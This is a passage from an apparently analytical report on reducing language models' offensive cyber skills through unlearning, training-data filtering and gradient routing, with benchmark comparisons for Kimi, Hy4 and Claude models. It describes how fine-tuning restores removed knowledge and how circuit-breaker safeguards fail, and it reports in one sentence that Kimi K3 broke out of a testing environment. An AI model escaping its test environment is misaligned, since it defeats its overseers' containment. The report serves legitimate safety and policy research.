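*Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (Lang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called UNCD-Cyber to detect cases like this. The test covers 13 broad components of attack knowledge, such as getting into a system, staying there and avoiding detection. These components come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do and how. GPT-4o wrote about 34,000 questions, and seven doctoral students in computer science checked them. The easier questions test a single technique, while the harder ones describe a scenario and usually involve more than one.

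A wrong answer to a question about two techniques doesn't reveal which one the model lacks. Lang and colleagues deal with this by borrowing a method from education, where teachers want to know which parts of a subject a pupil has mastered. They treat each model as a pupil, and treat versions saved partway through unlearning as further pupils. A statistical model then estimates how well each pupil has mastered each component:

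P(right answer) = σ( f( (θ − β) × q ) )

θ is the pupil's mastery of each component and β is how much mastery the question demands. q is a row of ones and zeros that marks which components the question tests, so the others drop out. f combines what remains into one number, which rises with mastery, and σ converts that number into a probability. The statistical model finds the values of θ and β that best fit all the recorded answers.

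Lang and colleagues tried eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, two open-weight models. Llama-3-8B answered 62.0% of the attack questions correctly at the start. Four of the methods combined gradient ascent or NPO with some protection for the retain set, and the breakdown for Llama-3-8B showed what their averages had concealed:

| Method | Protection for retained knowledge | Score on attack questions | What the breakdown showed |
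|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Ordinary training on the retain set | 16.8% | Still proficient in collecting data from a victim's systems |
| NPO | Ordinary training on the retain set | 50.1% | Reconnaissance largely unaffected |
| Gradient ascent | Penalty for changed outputs on the retain set | 56.3% | Loss mainly in one component, preparing the resources for an attack |
| NPO | Penalty for changed outputs on the retain set | 57.4% | Losses spread over several components |

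The last two scores are nearly the same, but the models have lost different things. The first row's score of 16.8% is below the 25% expected from guessing, so the finding that one component survived depends on the statistical model's estimate and needs some caution. A score below 25% also doesn't show that removal was more thorough. Gradient ascent without any protection took Llama-3-8B down to 13.9%, but the resulting model also got the lowest score in the study on a test of conversation, so it may have stopped giving usable answers.

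RMU barely worked in Lang and colleagues' study, lowering Llama-3-8B's score from 62.0% to 58.7% and Mistral-7B's from 58.9% to 48.9%. They used a different forget set, made from security companies' and researchers' reports on real threats, and went through it only once. We can't tell whether RMU failed because of the data, the training settings or the broader questions, but its success on WMDP-Cyber doesn't guarantee success on another test of attack knowledge.

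Across the models, the average still rose and fell closely with the overall mastery score, with a correlation of 0.93 (where 1 would be a perfect match). This makes it a reasonable way to rank methods by how much they remove, though it is a poor guide to what is left. Lang and colleagues used the breakdown to pick a surviving component in several altered models, had GPT-4o write more forget text about it, and ran unlearning again. Mastery of that component fell, and the models became slightly less useful.

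Whether a surviving component matters depends on what help the user needs. By Li and colleagues' argument about components, uneven removal could still be valuable if it takes away the one part that a novice can't manage alone. But if the novice already has a packaged exploit and needs help only with collecting the victim's data, the first model in the table could be as useful as it was before removal, despite its score of 16.8%.

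## Leaving attack material out of training

Filtering training data avoids altering weights that a model also uses for other things, but deciding which documents to remove is hard. A training collection can hold hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, and many of those that mention attacks are harmless or useful.

### How to filter a training set

A typical procedure has five steps:

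1. Define what to exclude. The developer collects examples of unwanted documents, and examples of similar documents that should stay.
2. Screen by keyword. A program searches every document for terms typical of the unwanted subject. This is cheap, and most documents contain none of the terms and go straight through.
3. Score the doubtful documents. A classifier, which is a small model trained on the examples from step 1, estimates how likely each flagged document is to be unwanted. The developer removes those that score above a cut-off.
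4. Replace the removed text. Otherwise the model trains on less text and may do worse at everything for that reason alone.
5. Train the model, and ideally a second one on the unfiltered data for comparison.

Keywords in a document don't show what a reward-based exercise teaches, so the developer has to review these exercises separately and drop any that reward a model for, say, exploiting a vulnerability.

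The classifier can make two kinds of error, and reducing one usually increases the other. Suppose a collection of 1,000,000 documents includes 10,000 that teach attack techniques. The keyword screen flags 9,800 of these, along with 90,200 harmless documents such as firewall manuals and code for opening network connections. The developer then has to choose a cut-off. With invented error rates, the options might look like this:

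| What the developer removes | Attack documents left in | Harmless documents lost |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the keywords flag | 200 | 90,200 |
| Flagged documents above a low cut-off (95% of attack documents, 30% of harmless ones) | 690 | 27,060 |
| Flagged documents above a medium cut-off (80% and 5%) | 2,160 | 4,510 |
| Flagged documents above a high cut-off (50% and 0.5%) | 5,100 | 451 |

Even at the low cut-off, the developer removes almost three harmless documents for every attack document. These harmless documents are the ones that look most like attack material, so they probably include much of what a security team would want its model to know.

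The harm from the 690 documents left in is harder to judge because it depends on how much they overlap. If they all describe the same ten techniques, the model may learn those ten as well as if the developer had filtered nothing, but it may learn 690 techniques badly if each document describes a different one that appears nowhere else.

### The biology experiment

O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford tried leaving dangerous biology material out of training. They wanted models that lacked the knowledge tested by WMDP-Bio, the companion to WMDP-Cyber.

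The researchers built the keyword list by having a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the unwanted topics, then dropping terms that were also common in general biology papers. This left 6,178 terms, and the program flagged any document that contained at least two of them. On a test set that included ordinary web text, this caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless.

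They trained their classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents. Most of the original examples were scientific papers, and a classifier trained only on those might have missed the same facts in another form, so they had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, articles and exams. They also included text about hacking as an example of what to keep.

They then trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The first stage used 500 billion tokens from the web, and the second used 50 billion that included more science and more practice at answering questions. The strong filter removed every document the keywords flagged, which was 8.4% of all documents in the first stage and 9.4% in the second. The weak filter did the same in the first stage but used the classifier in the second, where it removed 5.0%. Even when they used the classifier in both stages,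 filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest answer, without any knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used two stricter versions. For one, they discarded every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. For the other, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the options together.

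| Model | Stricter multiple choice | Answers scored separately | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

A model that guesses would get about 25% on either biology test. When the models had to judge each answer separately, filtering removed nearly all of their lead over guessing. On multiple choice, the weak filter removed only half of it:

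(43.0 − 34.0) / (43.0 − 25) = 50%

The other half may come partly from skill at multiple-choice tests that survived the attempt to remove shortcuts, and partly from inference based on the ordinary biology that the filter left in. The loss of general knowledge was small with the strong filter and negligible with the weak one.

### Trying to put the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on the kind of papers the filter had removed. They went through the material twice, for a total of about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models were still substantially resistant at the end, and had withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards applied after training.

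The main competing method was circuit breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles a model's activations when the unwanted subject comes up. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia-style articles unrelated to the subject made circuit breaking fail rapidly. The filtered models gained no hazardous knowledge from the same articles. This is good evidence that the two methods leave models in different states, because irrelevant text can disturb a safeguard that hides knowledge but can't teach a model facts the text doesn't contain.

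But O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Their fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and anyone equipped to run a hundred steps could easily run thousands. They think the main obstacle is finding good text to train on, which could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts.

Filtering didn't prevent the models from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked each question with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when they had the summary, while models with circuit breaking still tended to do poorly. Because the two safeguards cover different weaknesses, they suggest using both. When they fine-tuned the models and also supplied the summaries, every combination of safeguards failed.

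They add that if a model needs a search tool to find the dangerous information, a person could use the same tool directly, so the model may provide little uplift.

Teaching the models falsehoods didn't help. O'Brien and colleagues mixed rewritten papers full of errors into the training data, hoping to make the true facts harder to restore. The models became slightly slower to learn the true facts, but their scores on tests of hazardous knowledge often went up. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models more familiar with the subject and better at guessing.

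### What carries over to cyberattacks

The result about irrelevant fine-tuning should also apply to cyberattacks, since it doesn't depend on the subject. Filtering should add little overhead here too, at least for text.

It is less clear whether filtering would remove the right things. O'Brien and colleagues compared their success with other researchers' attempts to filter out toxic text, which sometimes made models easier to jailbreak. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of the training documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. If so, filtering should work well for the details of a particular exploit, but not for the ability to write a program that copies files and sends them across a network, because a model can learn that from many ordinary programs.

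Sorting the documents is probably harder too. Hazardous biology has a distinctive vocabulary, and a word like "phlebovirus" rarely appears in documents on other subjects. Malicious code uses largely the same commands as other code. A backup program and ransomware may both read every file on a disk, encrypt it and save the result. A classifier would have to tell them apart by their purpose, which may not be clear from the code. I expect cyber filtering to lose more harmless documents for each hazardous one it removes than biology filtering does, although we can't estimate how many more from the biology experiment.

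Restoring the knowledge also looks easier for cyberattacks than for biology. Li and colleagues gathered their cyber forget set by searching GitHub, which anyone can do, although much of what they found was poor. Answers about biological viruses are harder to check than exploits, which a computer can test automatically. A developer can therefore train a model by rewarding exploits that work, and needs less expert text.

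The point about search tools is weaker for malware, because the model may also write the program itself. Without the model, a person could still find a description of an attack technique but might not be able to turn it into a working program.

The results of the biology experiment may not hold for larger models. The models tested were small, answered single questions, and were weaker than other open models of their size. A model hundreds of times larger may be able to work out facts that a small one could only have memorised. O'Brien and colleagues call for experiments on larger models for this reason, but such experiments are expensive because each comparison requires training a model from scratch. Their own pretraining runs came under a computing contract worth $476,000.

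### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

Filtering depends on finding the unwanted documents. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method meant to cope better with the ones a developer misses. The developer keeps the unwanted documents in the training data but controls which part of the model learns from them, then deletes that part.

After each passage of text, the training program calculates a gradient, which indicates how changing each weight would affect the model's prediction loss. Ordinary training uses it to adjust all the weights. Gradient routing multiplies it by a number, called a mask, that depends on both the text and the part of the model. In simplified form:

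change to weight w after text t = − s × m(w, t) × g(w, t)

Here g is the gradient, s sets the step size, and m is the mask. If m is 1 everywhere, this is ordinary training. If m is 0 for some weight and some text, training on that text doesn't change that weight. The mask affects only learning, so the model still uses all its weights to produce output.

To remove a capability, Cloud and colleagues go through three steps:

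1. Expand. Add extra neurons, the small units that compute activations, to some of the layers.
2. Route. Train the model from scratch. On unwanted text, block or reverse learning in the original neurons of those layers, so that the new neurons take on the learning there.
3. Ablate. Delete the new neurons, then briefly fine-tune the model on retained text to repair any damage.

They tested gradient routing on a tiny model, with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories. They treated stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, about a fifth of the total, as unwanted. When they labelled only some of these stories, gradient routing was better than data filtering at removing the model's ability to predict them. They also report that it works on a model about 25 times larger.

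The reason seems to be an effect they call absorption. Once part of a model specialises in a subject, it apparently picks up related material that nobody has labelled. In another experiment, they routed the word "California" to a single place in a model's activations, and words they hadn't routed, including "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", became associated with the same place.

Absorption could be very useful for removing knowledge of cyberattacks. In the invented example above, the medium cut-off leaves 2,160 attack documents in the training data. A model trained with filtering alone learns from all of them as usual, whereas with gradient routing, some of what it learns from them might end up in the neurons the developer will delete.

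But absorption might also take in knowledge that a developer would want to keep, such as how to write code for scanning a network, which is related, perhaps closely, to code for attacking one. We can't tell from tests on children's stories whether the method can separate the two, because stories about forests and kitchens share little specialist knowledge that anyone would mind losing.

A company could also keep the complete model for approved security professionals and offer everyone else the version without the extra neurons. A single training run would then produce both of the versions that Li and colleagues proposed. The company would have to delete the extra neurons before publishing the weights.

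### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's model is a much larger test of leaving material out than the biology experiment, but its removal of cyber material was less thorough. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", meaning that Moonshot trained an existing model further. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion weights, about 400 times as many as the models in the biology experiment.

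According to The News International, Moonshot found cyber content in both the mid-training text, which developers use after the bulk of pretraining, and the reward-based exercises, which included vulnerability research tasks. Moonshot removed the material from both and kept general programming.

Kimi K3 had already been through its original pretraining by then, so K3.1 Pro's weights probably still contain whatever it inherited from attack material in that pretraining. This is an inference from how Moonshot describes the model. If it's right, we can't assume that K3.1 Pro would resist fine-tuning as the biology models did, because those models had never learned most of the unwanted facts, while K3.1 Pro may only have had less training in using them.

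Moonshot measured the effect on an internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a controlled environment. K3.1 Pro succeeded 81.0% of the time, and a similar version without the risk-reduction measures succeeded 90.5% of the time. We can describe the difference in two ways:

failures: from 100 − 90.5 = 9.5% to 100 − 81.0 = 19.0%, so they doubled

successes: 81.0 / 90.5 = 0.895, so about nine-tenths of them remained

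Both are correct, but an attacker cares about successes. The doubling is large only because the unfiltered version failed so rarely.

An attacker may also be able to try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the filtered version would succeed at least once in two attempts 1 − 0.19², or 96.4%, of the time, and the unfiltered version 99.1%. But if filtering left the model permanently unable to do certain tasks, trying again wouldn't help with those. Filtering would then be more valuable than it looks, especially if those tasks lead to the most damaging attacks. We can't tell from the average score which of these cases is closer to the truth.

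According to Moonshot, the filtered model still beat its predecessor, so the rest of the additional training more than made up for what filtering took away. K3.1 Pro is also very good at programming in general. Moonshot reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of realistic programming tasks, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. This general skill may explain some of the exploit skill that remained, but so may attack material that Moonshot failed to filter out or that Kimi K3 had already learned from.

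All of these figures come from Moonshot. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that the cyber results lack independent verification, and Maier pointed out on October 26 that nobody outside the company could check them until the weights came out. With the weights, outsiders could run their own tests on K3.1 Pro, but to measure what filtering achieved they would also need the unfiltered version. Publishing that version would defeat the purpose of the filtering, so an outside tester would need private access to it.

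Kimi K3, the starting point, has been tested independently. NIST reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, but the simulated network had no active defenders. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing. It never ran code of its own choosing in the 41 tasks that involved V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. The comparison models, which the testers ran with their safeguards switched off, did so in 20 tasks on average.

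The 32% and the 81.0% come from different tests, and Moonshot's may be much easier, so the gap between them doesn't show that Moonshot's newer model is far more dangerous. If outsiders ran K3.1 Pro on the tests used for Kimi K3, they could at least find out whether attackers would gain by switching to it.

### Tencent's Hy4

Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, released the AI model Hy4 on November 4 after trying to separate defensive from offensive material in its training data. Sunil and Baptista's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* reports that the company kept training that helps defenders, such as finding and repairing software flaws, and left out material about making hacking tools, getting into systems and probing them for weak points. A shorter Reuters report with the same title lists exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration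 testing among the exclusions.

Defenders also use reverse engineering and penetration testing. Reverse engineering means working out how a finished program operates without its original source code, and analysts do it to understand malware. Penetration testers break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses before attackers do. Tencent is therefore withholding some defensive skills as well.

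A model that can find flaws is useful to attackers, because finding a flaw is part of writing an exploit. Tencent's exclusions might do little to hinder someone who already knows how to write exploits, though they would hinder a novice more if the model really can't explain how to exploit the flaw. The flaw may not matter for malware that relies on a person opening an attachment.

Sunil and Baptista report that Tencent's own security specialists tested Hy4 and found no sign of higher risk in helping users break into software or get around security protections. The finding comes without a score or a comparison with an unfiltered Hy4, so we can't tell how much the exclusions contributed. A model that was bad at cyber tasks would produce the same finding without any filtering.

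Tencent promised to publish a report on its safety testing, and UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with cyber misuse safeguards* says the company planned to release the weights and technical documentation within days. The most useful thing the safety report could include is a comparison like Moonshot's.

### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government may have given both companies another reason to act. About a week before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, China proposed export controls on AI technology for cyberattacks. According to The Straits Times, the draft would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate or mutate malware, and would restrict tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. The draft was still open for public comment at the time.

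The journalists Ding and Anderson report that the ban would cover AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Language models that officials judge "world-leading" could also face restrictions on their use abroad.

Ding and Anderson write that Chinese developers reduced their models' offensive abilities "following" the proposal. Alibaba went further and released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. The controls may have been a motive, but the order of events doesn't establish that. Moonshot's stated aim of not extending the frontier of cyber capability would also help it avoid the "world-leading" label, but this connection is an inference. Moonshot publicly cited the risks of releasing such a model.

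The timing also suggests that the draft was not the whole explanation. Moonshot had to filter the material, train a model of about three trillion weights and test it against an unfiltered version, which would be hard to do in a week. It probably decided to filter before the draft appeared, although it may have known or guessed what was coming. Z.AI had already reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about vulnerabilities before it published the weights in August.

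There were other reasons to worry. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of a testing environment at the UK AI Security Institute. They also cite researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, who said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said publicly that models' cyber abilities would become strong enough to do real harm.

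A developer's motive affects what it will try to remove. A company that wants to stop novices has to work out what novices need, and may have to make its model less helpful with some ordinary programming. A company that mainly wants to stay below an official threshold can concentrate on removing the most advanced exploits, which determine how its model ranks against foreign rivals, and leave in most of what a beginner would ask for.

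## Whether malware writing needs special knowledge or general programming skill

Whether a developer could take out what a beginner would ask for depends on what writing malware involves. We can divide the work into five parts:

| Part of the work | Examples | Could a developer remove it and keep programming ability? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programming | Reading files, sending data over a network, handling errors | No |
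| Operating systems and networks | How programs start, what permissions they need, how computers log in to each other | Only small parts of it |
| Attack-specific know-how | How attackers stay unnoticed or keep their access | Largely, but defenders would lose it too |
| Details of particular vulnerabilities | Which version of a program has which flaw | Yes |
| Planning and debugging | Choosing the order of the steps, working out why code fails | No |

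Details of particular vulnerabilities are the easiest part of cyberattack knowledge to remove, because they are separate facts that most programmers seldom need, but they are also the easiest to replace. A model's training data doesn't include flaws discovered after it was collected, so anyone who wants to use a recent flaw has to supply the details anyway.

Programmers use these models for ordinary programming and debugging, so model developers can't remove those skills without ruining the product. Knowledge of operating systems is nearly as hard to remove. Developers could remove a few obscure details, but anyone who writes an installer or a remote-support tool needs to know how programs start and what permissions they have.

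Removal is therefore most promising for attack-specific knowledge, much of which appears in specialised writing that ordinary programming doesn't depend on. The main difficulty, raised by Barez and colleagues, is that a model may reconstruct the missing knowledge from what remains. For example, malware can survive a restart by using the same operating system features as legitimate software, so a model that has learned how those features work may not need to have been trained on anything about attackers.

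Exploit writing combines attack-specific knowledge, a close understanding of how programs use memory, and a great deal of debugging. A model can also get better at it through exercises that reward success. A developer can withhold the skill by leaving out these exercises if it comes mainly from them, but doing so will achieve little if the skill comes from general progress in programming and reasoning.

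### Claude Opus 5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026), a report on pre-release tests, states that Anthropic did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic thinks any cyber skill the model has probably comes from general improvement. The tests compared Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and with Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable model on cyber tasks, with the safeguards that normally block such work switched off.

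In one internal test, OSS-Fuzz, Anthropic gives the model an entry point into open-source software with all known flaws repaired, and no hint about where to look. The model has to find a new flaw and turn it into something an attacker could use. The test covers about 830 entry points in 228 projects. Scores rise in steps from 0.2 for crashing the program through a memory error to 1.0 for taking control of what the program does next.

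Opus 5 scored above zero on 79.4% of the targets, compared with 80% for Mythos 5 and 38.5% for Opus 4.8. But it reached the top score on only 4 targets, while Mythos 5 did so on 13. Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but weaker at exploiting them. The claim about exploitation would be shaky if it depended only on counts as small as 4 and 13.

A test on the Firefox browser gives larger numbers. Anthropic started the models off with crashes that an earlier Claude model had found in an old version of Firefox, and asked them to build an exploit that copies a secret file. There were 50 kinds of crash and five attempts at each, for 250 attempts in all. A model got half marks for partial control of the program and full marks for a working exploit. We can split its success rate into two factors:

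P(working exploit) = P(at least partial control) × P(working exploit, given at least partial control)

The last column of this table gives the second factor. The figures for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, two models Anthropic announced in April 2026, come from its system card for Opus 4.8.

| Model | At least partial control | Working exploit | Share of partial successes that became working exploits |
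|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 35.2% | 1.2% | 3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 8.8% | 13% |
| Opus 5 | 87.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| Mythos Preview | 86.8% | 70.8% | 82% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.0% | 88.4% | 98% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 got partial control about equally often, so nearly all of the difference between them comes from completing the exploit. Anthropic gave the models the crashes to start with, so the partial scores reflect skill at the early stages of exploitation more than skill at finding vulnerabilities, which is how Anthropic interprets them. OSS-Fuzz is better evidence of skill at finding vulnerabilities.

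The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 was narrower in other tests. ExploitBench, the test built on flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, awards up to 16 points for stages on the way to a full exploit. When the testers prompted models to keep going, Opus 5 averaged 10.14 points and Mythos 5 averaged 10.80. Over all their attempts, Opus 5 produced 99 full exploits, Mythos 5 produced 132, and Opus 4.8 produced 2.

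ExploitGym is a larger public test in which models must turn 869 known flaws into working exploits. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 started strongly when it had two hours for each flaw but fell behind Mythos 5 when both had six. That could mean Mythos 5 is better at difficult exploits that take hours of steady progress.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested early versions of Opus 5 on simulated networks with weaknesses that are common in real ones, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. The model starts with access to the network and has to carry out a long series of steps to reach a goal, such as stealing data. Opus 5 completed one simulated attack, The Last Ones, in 8 of 10 attempts, about as often as Mythos 5. In a similar simulation with some basic defences, it got to step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model,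 although on average it completed fewer steps than Mythos 5. It failed to complete a third simulation, of an industrial control system.

UK AISI judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly secured company networks after gaining access. The networks were simulated and had no active defenders to respond to the alarms the models set off. A model can get through a network partly by exploiting reused passwords or configuration errors, which takes knowledge of ordinary systems and good planning more than skill with memory errors. This may be why Opus 5 does relatively better on these networks than on Firefox.

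Planning doesn't close the gap between models on every test, though. The security company Irregular built CyScenarioBench to test whether models can plan and carry out multistage operations that require choosing between branches and recovering from mistakes. On the nine challenges Anthropic used, Mythos 5 succeeded 47.0% of the time, Opus 5 33.7% and Opus 4.8 24.4%.

### Why Opus 5 supports both sides

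Sceptics can point out that the number of working Firefox exploits rose from 22 out of 250 with Opus 4.8 to 131 out of 250 with Opus 5, although Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cyber tasks. If general progress can produce such an increase, leaving cyber exercises out of training may delay these abilities only until the next release.

Supporters of removal can point out that Mythos 5 produced 90 more working exploits than Opus 5 on the same test, even though Anthropic reports that Opus 5 is comparable to Mythos 5 on many general tests and ahead on some. Something other than the general ability measured by those tests therefore seems to help with exploits, and dedicated training is an obvious candidate.

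Neither comparison is a controlled experiment. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 may differ in size, training text, and amount of training on long programming tasks. The supporters' argument also assumes that Mythos 5 had cyber training that Opus 5 lacked, but Anthropic's statement covers only Opus 5. The sceptics' argument has a similar problem, because many things changed between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

In its statement, Anthropic also does not claim to have removed attack knowledge. It trained Opus 5 on sources including public web pages and text written by other models, either of which could include a good deal about attacks. Ordinary exercises in fixing memory errors would also teach a model some of what it needs to exploit them. So we can learn from Opus 5 what a model can do without dedicated practice, but very little about what it could do if it had never read about attacks.

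A controlled experiment would train two copies of one model that differ only in whether they train on cyber exercises. Moonshot's comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with a similar unfiltered version comes closer to this design than any comparison between Claude models.

### Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic has also tried to reduce a model's cyber skill directly. When it released Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Anthropic said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning that it tried to lower them without lowering the model's other capabilities. Anthropic didn't explain in the announcement how it did this or how much difference it made, but it did describe Opus 4.7 as notably better at advanced software engineering than its predecessor, Opus 4.6.

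That is roughly the pattern we would expect if the effort had worked, provided that cyber scores stayed where they were. Some did, going by the figures that thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, takes from Anthropic's system card:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles from competitions) | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| CyberGym (reproducing known vulnerabilities) | 74% | 73% | 83% |
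| Working Firefox exploits | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |

We can learn little from the first and last rows. Opus 4.6 already scored close to the maximum on Cybench, and the Firefox rates of 0.8% and 1.2% differ by only one working exploit (2 versus 3 in 250 attempts). CyberGym is more informative because Mythos Preview's higher score shows that improvement was possible, but Opus 4.7 didn't improve on Opus 4.6.

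But partial successes on Firefox rose from 22.8% for Opus 4.6 to 45.2% for Opus 4.7. In the system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic puts Opus 4.7 at 35.2%, which would still be an increase. If the effort reduced cyber skill broadly, it didn't reduce it enough to cancel out general progress on this measure. To judge the effort's effect, we would need to know how Opus 4.7 would have scored without it, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell.

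The cyber section of Opus 4.8's system card doesn't mention any attempt to reduce these skills in training, and the scores went up. Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.8% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym and wrote 22 working Firefox exploits, compared with 3 for Opus 4.7, but Anthropic found the two models roughly equal on OSS-Fuzz. We can't tell whether Anthropic had stopped trying to reduce these skills or general progress had outweighed the attempt.

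Filters made a far larger difference than anything in these training results. With Anthropic's safeguards on, Opus 4.7's success rate on CyberGym fell from 73.1% to 7.1%, and Opus 4.8's fell from 78.8% to 1.0%. Neither model scored any points on Firefox. Developers who keep their weights private can therefore block most of this work without removing knowledge from the model, at least when users don't try to get around the filters, but developers of open-weight models don't have this option.

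Anthropic seems to follow this approach with its later models. In October 2026, it expanded a programme that gives approved security professionals access to "advanced cyber capabilities" with fewer blocks (Anthropic, 2026). The programme covers Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, so the company evidently believes those models have advanced cyber skills.

### Where Mythos Preview's skill came from

Before Opus 5, the argument about practice and general progress centred on Claude Mythos Preview. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described it as a general-purpose model that was "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic withheld it from general release and gave access to organisations that maintain important software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (DeepLearning.AI)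 reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks and that its security skills came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously.

Beren Millidge, who works on training AI models, suspects otherwise. In a blog post that he calls "highly speculative", he guesses that most of the improvement came from rewarding the model for successful cyberattacks during training. He has no inside information about Anthropic. His argument goes like this:

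1. Cyberattacks are almost ideal for reward-based training, since it is much easier to check whether an attack worked than to invent one, and there is plenty of open-source software to practise on.
2. Anthropic already had most of what it needed, because it had trained earlier models on programming tasks and tested them for cyber skills.
3. Mythos Preview improved enormously at cyber tasks, substantially at programming and less at most other things.
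4. Sharp improvements in one skill usually come from training aimed at that skill, while a larger model tends to get modestly better at everything.

Therefore, Anthropic probably trained Mythos Preview on cyberattacks.

The first two premises show that Anthropic could have done this, and the other two are supposed to show that it did. Independent evidence supports the claim that the improvement was uneven. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined the results of about fifteen cyber tests, most of which measure how well models construct exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

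Epoch AI couldn't establish a similar jump in finding vulnerabilities. Organisations with access to Mythos Preview reported many more flaws than before, but they were also spending much more looking for them, and earlier models were already good at finding them. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked networking program, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Finding flaws may depend mostly on reading code well, which general training improves anyway. A large jump limited to exploits would fit Millidge's explanation better.

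The fourth premise is the weak point. An exploit requires many steps to succeed, so a modest improvement at each step can produce a sudden improvement in the result. Suppose an exploit takes 20 steps and a model has an independent 90% chance of succeeding at each. It will complete the exploit 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the time. If general training raises the chance to 98% per step, the model will complete it 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, of the time. On a test that counts only working exploits, this general improvement would look like a sudden gain in one specialised skill.

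*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think this happened. Cheng and colleagues were most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to turn vulnerabilities into building blocks and combine those into complete attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos Preview (2026) also reports a "striking leap" on many tests, so the improvement went well beyond security.

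Opus 5, released after Millidge wrote, is also evidence against his view. It produced 99 full exploits on ExploitBench, compared with 2 for Opus 4.8, and Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 for cyber tasks. If that is right, a model can improve this much without the training that Millidge thought Mythos Preview must have had. He could still be right about Mythos Preview, but the size of its improvement is no longer good evidence that it had such training.

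If Anthropic is right, leaving out cyber exercises won't stop a sufficiently good programming model from learning to write exploits. On Millidge's view, leaving them out should work, but somebody else could fairly easily train the skill into an open-weight model afterwards. He argues that other companies and open-source developers can recreate the exercises without enormous computing power, and he expected existing open models to reach a similar level within a year.

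### Kimi K3

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, a Moonshot model, did well on general tests but poorly on exploits. This seems to show that exploit skill does not simply follow general skill. The exploit results come from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that tests AI models.

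The testers used ExploitBench and The Last Ones:

| Model | ExploitBench score | Average progress through The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | Step 11 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | Step 17 of 32 |
| Leading US models | 76% | Step 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 scored 42% as high as the US models on exploits and got 60% as far on the simulated network. This is only weak evidence that exploits were its particular weakness, because points on one test aren't equivalent to steps on the other, and the exploit test used 41 flaws in a single program. UK AISI and CAISI could run only a few of their tests because of how Moonshot's model was hosted, so they give Kimi K3's overall cyber rating a wider margin of error than the other models'.

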